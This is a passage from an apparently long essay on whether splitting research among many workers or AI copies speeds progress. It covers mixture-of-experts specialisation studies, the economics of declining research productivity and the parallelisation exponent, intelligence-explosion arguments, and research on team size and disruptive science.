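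*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats training as a fixed cost, which does not rise with the number of copies. Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) point out in *Train once, deploy many* that developers often train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, while each copy runs on a few dozen. Developers can justify spending far more on training a model than anybody could spend on educating one person, because so many copies will use the result.

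In the extreme case, every copy is already as good at every task as a specialist would be. Dividing the tasks among copies then doesn't raise output per worker, but coordinating them still takes effort. Becker and Murphy note that the best team in this case has one member. Copies could still work in parallel, but if a job is small enough, it would be better for one copy to do all of it.

The extreme case assumes that training a model in everything makes it no worse at anything. Whether that is true depends on how much training in one field helps in another. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that output is proportional to I·T^c, where T is the computing power spent on training, I is the computing power spent on running the model, and c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. They expect this to hold only over a limited range, and for any given task, training beyond some level probably brings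 no meaningful improvement.

Suppose a developer has a fixed training budget and ten fields to cover. If training in one field is useless in the other nine, a general model that divides the budget equally between them is no better at chemistry than a chemistry model trained on a tenth of the budget. If everything the general model learns is equally useful in all ten fields, it has in effect ten times as much training in chemistry as the chemistry model and, with c = 1, produces ten times as much for the same running costs.

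A third possibility is interference, in which learning one skill damages another because both depend on the same weights. In that case, the ten separate models would be better. All three effects probably happen to some extent, and the balance presumably varies between fields.

### Reasons to specialise that survive copying

When a copy of a model switches to a new project, it has to read the relevant papers, code and results into its context. Smith described a similar loss of time when workers switch tasks, though his workers lost it by dawdling and walking to another building. Because context is limited, several copies that each take one part of a large project can hold more of the detail between them than a single copy can. This favours giving copies different roles, but the copies can have identical weights and can swap roles by exchanging notes.

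Shared equipment is another reason to divide roles. Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, trained pairs of AI agents by trial and error to make soup in a simulated kitchen. The agents could each make their own soups, or one could bring the ingredients while the other served. The researchers adapted Amdahl's law to estimate how much faster two all-round cooks would be than one:

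S = 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + …),

where f₁ is the share of the time that the first step takes and s₁ is how many times faster two agents can do that step than one. Suppose half of the time goes on a step that requires the pot. With a single pot, s is 1 for that step and 2 for the others, so S = 1/(0.5 + 0.25) = 1.33. With two pots, S is 2. Mieczkowski and colleagues predicted that agents would specialise when S is low, and the agents mostly did. In environments with more possible situations, however, they tended to specialise even where all-round cooks would have been faster. The fact that agents settle into separate roles is therefore weak evidence that they should. The same reasoning suggests that a laboratory with one microscope should give its other workers something else to do, whether they are people or robots.

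Babbage's principle applies more directly to AI, with computing costs in place of wages. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that under the standard recipe, a developer using ten times as much training computation makes the model about three times as large, so it costs about three times as much to run. To save on running costs, developers often train a smaller model for longer than the recipe recommends. They can also train a small model on the outputs of a more capable one, a method called distillation.

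If a cheaper model can do nine-tenths of the steps in a job at a tenth of the cost per step, dividing the job reduces the total cost to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 of the original, a reduction by a factor of more than five. The cheaper model only has to be good enough for the easy steps, as de Prony's 60 to 80 calculators were, and does not have to be a specialist.

Identical copies tend to think alike, which is another reason to want different workers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks from AI, adds that systems built on the same model may share weaknesses. Models with different training would probably share fewer weaknesses, but this supports variety more than specialisation, since ten general models from ten developers might vary as much as ten specialists.

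### Experts inside one network

Many large language models already contain a kind of division of labour, called a mixture of experts. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a series of layers. An ordinary model uses all its weights on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) gives a typical range of 8 to 128 experts per layer and notes that these models can use as little as 2% to 15% of their weights on any one token.

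Let x be the list of numbers that represents a token, and let hᵢ(x) be the router's score for expert i. The router turns the scores into shares that add up to 1,

gᵢ(x) = e^(hᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ e^(hⱼ(x)),

and keeps the k experts with the largest shares. The output of the layer is the sum of gᵢ(x)·Eᵢ(x) over those experts, where Eᵢ(x) is what expert i computes. If four experts have shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and k is 2, the layer returns 0.5·E₁(x) + 0.3·E₂(x), and the other two experts do no computation. Without some correction, training tends to send almost everything to a few experts, and the rest learn little. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for uneven use.

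Most of the evidence is against experts specialising by subject, with one for medicine and another for mathematics, as their name suggests. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) cites some early studies of multilingual models that did find experts mainly serving particular languages. For each expert, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 text features that best predicted when it would be active, and grouped them by meaning. If each expert covered one subject, all 20 would fall into one group. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, they fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with about 16.6 for random assignment, so each expert has only a loose theme. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) reports that in the deeper layers, texts on unrelated subjects activate nearly the same experts.

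Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied individual neurons, the small units that make up each expert. In six models, they picked out the most important 6.25% of neurons for each of several kinds of text, such as mathematics, medicine and code. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared only 15% to 24%. The neurons for one subject are spread over experts that also serve other subjects, although some experts contain more than their share of them, and the router tends to choose those experts. This explains how researchers could disagree about whether experts specialise, since the specialisation exists but doesn't follow the boundaries between experts.

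Interference may be one reason why experts mix unrelated skills. Lasy and colleagues argue that two skills can share an expert with little confusion if they are rarely used at the same time. A human department instead groups related specialists, because they need to talk to each other. Lasy and colleagues' other explanation is that the training penalty for using experts unevenly pushes tokens from the same text towards different experts. If so, the mix of skills is partly a by-product of training and may not be the best arrangement.

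Experts in a mixture-of-experts model resemble human specialists mainly in how they save resources. Babbage's factory paid for only the skill each step needed, and the model similarly runs only some of its experts at each step. The comparison is weak in almost every other respect. An expert handles fragments of text and could not do a job by itself. It is also trained together with the router and the other experts, so nobody has to arrange how work passes between them. Because the model is used as a single general system, its success does not show that separately trained models would work well together.

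### One general system or many specialists

People combine skills when learning them takes little enough time and effort, which is an argument for a single general AI system. Becker and Murphy observe that degrees in both law and economics are more common than degrees in both medicine and economics, because medical training takes much longer. Someone with both degrees avoids the work of coordinating a lawyer with an economist. An AI model needs the extra training only once for all its copies, so rare combinations such as medicine, economics and statistics become practical. If good ideas often come from connecting distant subjects, as Smith thought of his philosophers, the general system has an advantage that coordination between specialists would not fully replace.

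General workers are also easier to keep busy. In Babbage's figures, fixing the heads on a pound of pins takes four hours and pointing takes 0.3 hours, so one pointing team needs about 13 head-fixers to keep up with it. Babbage noted that if the best division of the work requires a certain number of workers, factories that don't employ an exact multiple of that number will have higher costs. A general model can switch tasks as demand changes. A rarely used specialist model either occupies chips while it waits for work or takes time to load.

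Many specialist models may cost less to run than copies of one general model. Once a small model is good enough at a routine task, using a larger one wastes computing power, and the waste grows with the number of copies. Specialists may also be the better choice where training in one field does little to improve performance in another, or makes it worse. Some expertise isn't available for general training. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that useful work can depend on local information, specialised tools and permissions. For example, a hospital may let one system read its patients' records but refuse to share them with a developer, so copies of the general model would lack that knowledge.

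A developer can also combine the two by having a general model plan the work and cheaper models do the routine parts. How much this saves depends on the cost of checking. De Prony's second group could verify the additions without repeating them, which kept the scarce mathematicians free. In the earlier example, the cheap model reduced the cost of a job to 0.19 of the original. If the expensive model has to check every one of the cheap model's steps, and each check costs half as much as doing the step itself, the total rises to 0.64. The same budget then covers about 1.6 times as many jobs as it did originally, instead of more than five times as many.

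## The long-run record of human science

The formulas for parallel work are hard to apply to science as a whole, because nobody knows its steps in advance. But there is a long record of what happened as more people took up research, and economists have used it to try to estimate how much the extra people added.

### Counting researchers and papers

The first scientific journals appeared in London and Paris in 1665. Derek de Solla Price's history *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) counts about ten by 1750, 100 by the early nineteenth century, 1,000 by about 1850 and 10,000 by about 1900. A tenfold rise every fifty years means a doubling about every fifteen. If the number of scientists doubles that often and a career lasts 45 years, seven out of eight scientists who have ever worked are working now. Price estimated that 80% to 90% of all the scientists in history were alive when he wrote.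 He pointed out that this growth could not continue, because there would eventually be more scientists than people.

Growth has been slower since then, but it has not stopped. *Growth Rates of Modern Science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2021) puts the long-run growth of publications at about 4.1% a year, which doubles the total every 17 years. The US National Science Board counted about 3.3 million new science and engineering articles in 2022. UNESCO's 2021 science report puts the number of researchers worldwide in 2018 at about 8.9 million, counting two half-time researchers as one. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) finds that the number of researchers in 18 mostly rich countries doubled between 1980 and 2010, and that the share of the American labour force working in research has tripled since the 1960s.

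These figures clearly show that parallel work has increased the amount of research done. In one year, 8.9 million researchers put in as much time as about 220,000 forty-year careers.

The knowledge all this work has produced is much harder to measure. A count of papers gives a paper on a new antibiotic the same weight as one on a small variation of an old experiment. Researchers whose careers depend on publishing have a reason to split one result into three papers, which raises the count without adding knowledge. Some papers are wrong, and others repeat earlier work that the researchers didn't know about. Databases also add journals and languages over time, so part of the growth in the count comes from better coverage.

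### More research effort without faster growth

Economists usually measure the results of research by total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. It rises when technology improves. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compared productivity growth in the United States with the growth of research effort since the 1930s.

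To measure effort, they took national spending on research and development and on similar products such as software, books and films. They divided this by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. The result is the number of graduates the money could have hired. If spending and graduates' pay both double, effort stays the same. Some of the money paid for equipment and materials, so the measure covers research resources in general, not just people.

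Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century, or by 4.3% a year, while productivity growth was somewhat slower at the end of the period than at the beginning. Research productivity, which is productivity growth divided by research effort, therefore fell 41-fold, or by 5.1% a year. Nearly all of this fall comes from the rise in effort, since the slowdown in growth alone would have reduced research productivity by a factor of less than two.

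Computer chips are the best-known example in the study. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a pattern known as Moore's law. In the version Bloom and colleagues published in 2020, a doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so the industry's expansion of research only kept the pace steady.

The extra researchers kept the pace from falling as the doublings became harder, although the constant doubling time does not show how much they contributed. A workforce the size of the one in 1971 would have taken longer over the later doublings. If progress is proportional to effort, it would have needed about 36 years for a doubling that the larger workforce managed in two.

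### Objections to the measurement

Bloom and colleagues looked at individual products and found in every case that growth in the number of products could not explain the fall in research productivity. Several growth theorists had proposed that explanation in the late 1990s, arguing that researchers might be as productive as ever but spread across more products. If an economy has ten times as many researchers and ten times as many kinds of product, each product gets the same attention as before and may improve at the same rate. But Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell by about 5% a year for seed yields, and at a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85% of the firms they studied, by around 10% a year on average, though they consider the firm data less reliable than the case studies.

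The size of the fall depends on which spending is counted. For chips, Bloom and colleagues find a fall of 8-fold to 26-fold as they vary how much of each company's research they include. If they count only the chip-maker Intel, the fall is 347-fold, but Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so its research budget was bound to grow much faster than the industry's.

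Missing data could exaggerate the fall if the early figures leave out more spending than the later ones. To reduce this problem, Bloom and colleagues included companies that few people now remember, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Ideas borrowed from other fields would make the fall look smaller than it is, because chip researchers look more productive than they are when, for example, a discovery in materials science improves chips.

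Another objection is that American productivity also benefits from foreign research, which the national figures leave out. Including it probably wouldn't change the conclusion, because other countries expanded their research too. In the 18 countries that Ekerdt and Wu examined, productivity growth stayed at about 1% a year until 2000 and then dropped, while the number of researchers doubled.

The objection that I find hardest to dismiss concerns the quality of the researchers.

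If the most able people become researchers first, each expansion of the research workforce brings in less able ones, and output per researcher falls even if ideas are as easy to find as before.

### Whether recruits became less able

Ekerdt and Wu estimated this effect from earnings. In their model, people differ in how much they would gain from college and in how good they would be at research and at other graduate jobs, and each person chooses the most rewarding path. Nobody can observe ability directly, but the model predicts patterns in pay. For example, if expansion draws in less able people, the gap between the best-paid and worst-paid researchers should widen, and it has widened considerably since 1960. Researchers who left for other work had been earning about 8% less than those who stayed, so people close to choosing other work seem to be less able than the average researcher.

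The model implies that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. A later version, by Ekerdt and Wu (2026), extends the period to 2021 and gives a fall of 52.6%. Almost all of the fall comes from the expansion of college education. The share of graduates who go into research has declined, which slightly raised the average.

Other evidence points the same way. Ekerdt and Wu cite a study by Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, which found that the average IQ of new PhD students dropped substantially after Denmark expanded its PhD places in 2002. American inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s got about 43% fewer citations to each year's patents than those who received theirs in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year. Ekerdt and Wu warn that part of this gap could reflect less experience and the growing burden of knowledge rather than lower ability.

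*Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* concludes that the true fall in research productivity is half of what earlier studies found. That can still leave most of the decline unexplained. For example, Bloom and colleagues report an eightfold fall between the 1960s and the 2000s. If researchers' average ability halved over that period, a fourfold fall would still need another explanation.

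Ekerdt and Wu's correction for ability also risks repeating one already made. Bloom and colleagues argue that their measure already allows for ability, because less able researchers earn less and so add less to spending. But they divide spending by the pay of the average graduate, who they admit may have become less able as more people went to college. If so, their measure overstates the growth in effort. Since Ekerdt and Wu trace nearly the whole decline in ability to college expansion, at least part of their correction should apply.

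This loss comes from recruiting people and has no direct counterpart among copies of an AI model, since the millionth copy is as able as the first.

### The idea production function

Economists describe the other losses with an equation called the idea production function:

Ȧ/A = α · S^λ · A^(−β).

Here A is the level of technology and Ȧ/A is the proportional rate at which it improves, such as 2% a year. S is research effort, and α is a constant that sets the scale. The parallelisation exponent, λ, determines how much faster progress becomes when effort rises. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the rate of progress. If λ is less than 1, the rate less than doubles, and this shortfall is called the stepping-on-toes effect. For example, doubling effort raises the rate by 68% if λ is 0.75, and by only 15% if λ is 0.2.

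The exponent β describes fishing out. When β is positive, each percentage improvement takes more effort than the one before. With β = 1, for instance, doubling the level of technology halves the percentage growth rate that a given research effort produces.

Many papers write the same equation as Ȧ = α · S^λ · A^φ, where φ = 1 − β. This form makes it easier to see that existing knowledge can both help and hinder research. Researchers have better tools and theories than their predecessors, but the easiest discoveries have already been made. If φ lies between 0 and 1, knowledge helps researchers make larger absolute improvements, but not large enough to keep the percentage growth rate constant.

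The interpretation of Moore's law depends on λ. In 2014, a workforce the size of the one in 1971 would have needed 36 years to achieve one doubling if λ = 1, about 17 years if λ = 0.75, and fewer than four if λ = 0.2. In the last case, the enormous expansion of chip research less than doubled the pace of progress.

### Why history cannot easily separate the two losses

Research effort and technology have both risen fairly steadily, so either loss could explain why growth didn't accelerate. Suppose effort grows at a constant rate n and technology at a constant rate g. For g to stay constant, the gain from extra effort has to cancel the loss from fishing out, which requires

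λn = βg, or λ/β = g/n.

The long-run record therefore determines the ratio of λ to β but not their separate values. If effort grows by 4.3% a year and technology by 1.5%, the ratio is about 0.35. Severe fishing out with no stepping on toes would produce the same history as mild fishing out with severe stepping on toes.

A sudden expansion of research effort would have very different effects in the two worlds. The table shows what happens in each if effort jumps tenfold and then keeps growing at 4.3% a year.

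| λ | β that fits the same history | Rate of progress just after the expansion | Level of technology after 10 years, relative to no expansion | Eventual level, relative to no expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.87 | 10 times as fast | 64% higher | 2.2 times as high |
| 0.75 | 2.15 | 5.6 times as fast | 47% higher | 2.2 times as high |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 1.6 times as fast | 9% higher | 2.2 times as high |

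The eventual gain is the same in every row because it depends only on the ratio. λ determines how long the gain takes to arrive. Predicting whether a much larger research workforce would bring results sooner therefore requires knowing λ itself, and a century of steady growth provides little information about it. Abrupt changes in effort would be more informative, as would comparisons between fields or countries that differed only in how fast their effort grew.

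### Estimates of the parallelisation exponent

Economists' many estimates of λ vary widely. Sequeira and Neves (2018), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined the existing estimates statistically and found an average of around 0.2, which implies very large losses. They also found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish some kinds of result more readily than others. Estimates tend to be higher when studies measure research resources by labour, and lower when they include only rich countries.

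The true value may be higher than 0.2, because errors in measuring research effort usually make its effect look smaller than it is. Sequeira and Neves found higher values in studies that used instrumental variables, a statistical method that can correct for such errors. This is what we would expect if measurement errors had lowered the estimates in the other studies.

A companion analysis makes the low figure harder to accept. *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018) combined estimates of how much past knowledge helps new research (φ in the second equation) and found an average slightly below 1. But if λ is 0.2, the growth rates used for the table require φ to be about 0.43. If φ were 0.9, technology would have grown by 8.6% a year, far faster than it did. The two averages come from different sets of studies and need not agree exactly, but they cannot both describe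 the long-run record of the whole economy.

Many growth models set λ at around 0.75, more by convention than by measurement. Bloom and colleagues use 1 in their main calculations and 0.75 as a check, and write that there is no consensus on the right value. Their conclusion that research productivity fell doesn't depend on the choice. The 41-fold fall since the 1930s that they estimate with λ = 1 becomes about 19-fold with λ = 0.75 and about 3-fold with λ = 0.2. A lower λ means that more of the decline came from crowding and less from new ideas becoming harder to find.

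Some questions about research policy can be answered without knowing precisely how much researchers get in each other's way. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, built a model that includes this crowding, known as stepping on toes, along with several other reasons why an economy might do too much or too little research. They found that economies typically do too little. The exceptions required both extremely strong crowding and very high interest rates. Additional researchers can be worth hiring despite the crowding if their discoveries are valuable enough.

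The value of λ may also depend on how quickly effort grows. Bloom and colleagues suggest that duplication would be a serious problem if a country tried to double its research within a year, but a smaller one if the expansion took decades. With more time, researchers can found new fields and institutions and spread across more problems. Most of the historical evidence concerns gradual growth, so it may make a sudden expansion look more productive than it would be.

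### Instruments, printing, education and computers

Other things changed after 1665 besides the growing number of researchers. Some advances needed a new instrument and very few people. Galileo discovered four moons of Jupiter in 1610 with a telescope he had built, and astronomers without telescopes could not have done so, however many there were. Other work, such as testing thousands of crop varieties, needs many people and fairly simple equipment.

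The causes usually depended on each other. Printing made parallel work more useful, because a researcher in one city could build on results from another without repeating them. Mass education supplied the researchers and taught them enough to specialise. Specialised trades made the lenses, pumps and later the computers that researchers across fields used. Specialisation was also partly a response to the burden of knowledge, so some of it only offset that burden.

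Because the number of researchers and their productivity multiply, there is no unique way to divide the credit between them. Suppose a field gets ten times as many researchers, and better instruments make each of them five times as productive. If nothing is lost to crowding, the field produces fifty times as much. Without the extra researchers it would have produced five times as much, and without the instruments ten times. Removing the extra researchers would therefore cut output by 90% and removing the instruments would cut it by 80%, which add up to more than 100%.

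The aggregate figures don't resolve the problem, because the measure that Bloom and colleagues use counts a dollar spent on a microscope the same as a dollar of salary. An estimate of λ based on it therefore describes the return on research resources as a whole. The measure also misses some improvements in quality. A computer bought in 2010 could do far more than one bought for the same sum in 1970. If this made researchers more effective, their true effort rose by more than 23-fold, and the losses from crowding and fishing out must have been larger than the figures imply.

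The record supports the view that the present volume of research required parallel work, since no instrument would let one person do the work of millions. It doesn't show what fraction of the resulting knowledge a smaller workforce with the same instruments would have found.

### Whether more people meant faster progress

Over a much longer period than the history of journals, larger populations seem to have made faster progress. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer assumed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something everybody can then use, so more people produce more inventions. Before modern times, better technology mainly allowed more people to survive, so population growth should have sped up as the population rose. Kremer found that it did for most of human history, until birth rates fell in the twentieth century.

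He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. By around 1500, the landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most people and the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, followed by Australia and then Tasmania. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out.

The ranking fits Kremer's theory, but it covers only five places. Larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate and more opportunities for trade. Even if population was the cause, the comparison cannot distinguish the benefit of having more people search for ideas from the benefit of dividing work more finely.

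In Kremer's simplest model, the rate of progress is proportional to population, so λ = 1 and β = 0. That contradicts the evidence from the twentieth century, when research effort rose and growth did not. But the two periods are compatible if fishing out was always present and a feedback outweighed it in the distant past. Suppose better technology raises research effort, so that S is proportional to A^k. The idea production function then makes the rate of progress proportional to A^(λk − β), which rises over time if λk is greater than β. In the distant past, better technology increased the number of people and so the number of inventors. It no longer does so in rich countries, where research effort has grown largely because a rising share of people work in research. That share cannot rise indefinitely. Some forecasts of AI research assume that AI would restore the feedback.

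Bloom and colleagues note that Kremer also considered that λ could exceed 1, because people in a larger network have more ideas to combine. This could well be true of small, isolated populations, but it is less plausible for a field with thousands of researchers, none of whom can read everything the others publish.

### Whether the record applies to faster or better minds

All this evidence concerns brains of roughly the same kind and speed. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes three positions on what would happen if AI systems worked on improving AI. In the most pessimistic, performance rises only with the logarithm of effort, because most searches become exponentially harder, so millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one. The middle position is based on the steady growth of the world economy, which AI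 would gradually speed up. The third, which Yudkowsky defends, is that AI could improve itself far faster than human institutions have ever grown.

He rejects economic history as a guide mainly because people have never been able to use their discoveries to redesign their own brains. Agriculture, science and computers made people more productive, but they did not give anyone a faster or larger brain. He looks instead to human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improvements in intelligence apparently did not require exponentially more natural selection. He calls this version of the argument greatly simplified. Natural selection also works so differently from engineering that the comparison gives only weak evidence about how hard it is to design better minds.

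Yudkowsky prefers faster minds to larger populations because people exchange ideas slowly, through speech and writing, while the parts of one brain are in constant contact. In a 1999 chess match that illustrates the point, Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who voted on each move with advice from several strong young players. Kasparov won after 62 moves. The world team played far better than its average member could have, but it did not come close to using 50,000 times the brainpower of one person. However, chess suits crowds poorly because each move depends on the last and a vote is a crude way to combine ideas, whereas research lets people work on thousands of separate problems at once.

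François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that exponentially growing effort in science has produced only linear progress. In his view, physics did not advance more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950, although it had far more researchers and, later, computers. He attributed this to the fact that each field gets harder, communication becomes more of a burden, and researchers need longer training. He expected similar obstacles to hold back an AI that tried to improve itself.

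Whether progress looks linear depends on how one measures it. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort on chips rose 18-fold and the number of transistors on a chip rose about three million-fold, so each doubling of effort went with a roughly 35-fold increase in transistors. Bloom and colleagues nevertheless find an 18-fold fall in research productivity in the same data, because they count equal percentage gains as equal progress. They acknowledge that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Physics has no agreed unit like the transistor, so Chollet's comparison of two half-centuries rests on his judgement of which discoveries mattered.

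Chollet's obstacles would also affect AI to different degrees. Copying would remove most of the training, and speed would help with long chains of steps, but neither would make the remaining discoveries easier. Rapid progress may even make fishing out more visible. Bloom and colleagues suggest this happened with chips, where research productivity may have fallen so quickly because the industry expanded its research so much.

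## Studies of research teams and specialists

The national totals in the previous section treat research effort as a single quantity. Records of individual papers and patents give more detail, including who worked together, in which field, and how often later researchers cited the result. Most studies of these records compare teams that chose their own size, so they can show that large and small teams differ, but not that size causes the difference.

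### Longer training and narrower expertise

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) looked for signs that inventors face a burden of knowledge, the growing amount that researchers have to learn. He expected them to train longer and specialise more narrowly, which would force them to work in teams. His example is the microprocessor, which Ted Hoff conceived and developed with Stan Mazor. Neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip, so they needed a third engineer, Federico Faggin.

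Jones used records of 2.9 million American patents, of which the 2.1 million from 1975 to 1999 name the inventors. Patents do not give ages, so he searched a website of public records for 224,152 of the inventors and found a unique match for 56,281. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 by the end of the period, and it increased in all 36 technological categories. The age at which inventors received their first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. To measure specialisation, he estimated the probability that a solo inventor would change fields between one patent and the next. That probability fell by about 6% per decade.

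He also compared fields, estimating how much knowledge lay behind a patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. In fields where this count was high, inventors worked in larger teams and changed fields less often, as he expected, but they did not start inventing later. The average age at first patent was about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories, including furniture and nuclear equipment.

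Jones explains this by how people choose careers. If one field required five more years of training than another for the same income, fewer people would enter it. Training time is therefore about the same in every field, and inventors in a field with more to learn each learn a smaller share of it. In his model, a person who covers a share b of a field with D units of knowledge must learn b × D units. If D doubles and training time stays the same, b halves. Inventors who cover less of a field have fewer ideas. For example, if the number of ideas rises with the square root of b, halving b leaves each inventor with 29% fewer.

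The evidence on age is the weakest. Jones warns that the inventors whose ages he found are not a random sample, and the trend comes from people who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35. Training could also have grown longer for other reasons, such as employers asking for higher degrees.

### The spread of teams

Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi (2007), in *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge*, found a shift towards teams in 19.9 million papers. In science and engineering, the average number of authors rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years, and 170 of 171 subfields shifted towards teams. Expensive equipment cannot be the whole reason, because even in mathematics, which needs little equipment, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57%.

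Papers by teams also received more citations. In science and engineering, a team's paper received 1.7 times as many as a single author's in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. In the 1950s, single authors were more likely than teams to write the most cited papers, but by the end of the period a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a single author's to reach 1,000 citations. Excluding self-citations reduced teams' citation advantage by only 5% to 10%.

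However, the average paper by then had 3.5 authors, so a team's paper earned fewer citations per author than a single author's did. Teams may still be efficient, since each member may spend only part of their time on a paper, and some papers need skills that no one person has. Wuchty and colleagues had no data on how many hours or months a paper took, so they could not calculate how much teamwork sped up research, if at all.

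### Team size and disruption

Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, argued that large and small teams do different kinds of work. They called a paper disruptive if later researchers cite it without citing the work it built on, as though it had replaced that work. If later researchers cite it together with its predecessors, it develops them. The disruption index is

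D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R),

where N_F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N_B is the number that cite both, and N_R is the number that cite only the references. It runs from −1 for purely developing work to 1 for purely disruptive work.

Wu and colleagues calculated the index for more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects, and for more than 65 million in the version published in 2019, *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. In all three areas, disruption fell as teams grew. Single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the 5% most cited, but 72% more likely to write one among the 5% most disruptive. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist in teams of different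 sizes, so the effect does not come mainly from differences between people who like working alone and people who don't.

But another of their results suggests that being small is not enough to make a team disruptive. Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from major government funders, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because reviewers prefer cautious proposals, or because a team with a funded plan has to stick to it.

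Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, object that the disruption index depends on how many references a paper lists. For example, if 60 later papers cite a paper alone, 20 cite it with its references and 120 cite only the references, its score is (60 − 20)/200, or 0.2. The paper could have reported the same discovery but listed more of the relevant literature. If 25 of the 60 later papers also cite one of the added references, as do 180 papers not previously counted that never cite the paper itself, the score becomes (35 − 45)/380, or about −0.03.

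Larger teams list more references, which would make their papers look less disruptive. Huang and Xie tested this idea on 47 million papers by randomly deleting references from teams' papers until their lists were as short as those of single authors. Disruption then rose with team size. They also proposed a new measure that calculates the index for one reference at a time and averages the results. It rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. A Nobel Prize-winning paper outranks an ordinary paper 98% of the time on the new measure, compared with 73% on the old one.

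Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. They give the example of a 1995 paper on cooling sodium atoms into a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of matter. Another group had just done this with rubidium, so the sodium paper extended a discovery rather than replacing it. Its score is −0.55 on the old index and +0.61 on the new measure. Of 107 Nobel Prize-winning papers that the old index classes as developing earlier work, the new measure classes 106 as disruptive.

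The reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 150. Even if all 150 papers that cite the reference also cite the paper, another 850 cite the paper but not the reference, and the score for that reference is (850 − 150)/1,000 = 0.7. Lin and colleagues show that a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper cannot produce a negative score. Most reference lists consist largely of little-known work, so a famous paper will nearly always have a positive average. This probably helps the new measure pick out prize-winning papers, and it may also favour large teams, whose papers receive more citations.

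Lin and colleagues then compared papers with the same number of references, using 9.4 million journal articles. Teams were still more likely than single authors to write a paper among the 5% that most strongly develop earlier work. This supports half of the 2019 finding but leaves open whether small teams write more of the most disruptive papers when reference lists are equally long. Huang and Xie find that the old index falls steeply as the number of references rises to about 30, while Lin and colleagues find no consistent trend.

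For now, the evidence on disruption is a poor guide to how large a team should be. Huang and Xie say they have not estimated the effect of adding an author, and large teams may work on different problems or have more money.

### Very large fields

A field can be crowded even if all its teams are small. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) compared small and large fields using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of the 50 most cited papers changes a lot from one year to the next (a correlation of 0.25). In a field that publishes 100,000, the same papers stay near the top (a correlation of 0.74). As electrical engineering grew from about 10,000 to 100,000 papers a year, the share of citations that went to the top 1% of papers rose from 8.6% to 16.7%.

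Chu and Evans think readers with too much to read fall back on the papers everybody already knows. New ideas that appear at the same time also split readers' attention, so none gets enough to spread through the field. Experienced researchers, too, cited the famous papers more often as their field grew.

New papers were also less disruptive in large fields. The share that reached the top 5% on the disruption index was 8.8% in a field with 1,000 papers a year and 0.6% in one with 100,000. The larger field still produced more of these highly disruptive papers, 600 a year compared with 88, so a hundredfold increase in papers went with a roughly sevenfold increase in highly disruptive ones. If papers were a good measure of research effort and disruptive papers of progress, the parallelisation exponent would be about 0.4. Neither is a good measure, so this is only a rough indication that crowding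 could be severe without stopping progress.

Fields also tend to grow as they age, and an old field may have a stable set of leading papers because researchers have learned which ideas work. Chu and Evans found that a field's size had an effect beyond the passage of time, but they could not rule out other causes. Part of the stability may be statistical, since large citation counts fluctuate proportionally less than small ones.

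### The dispute over declining disruptiveness

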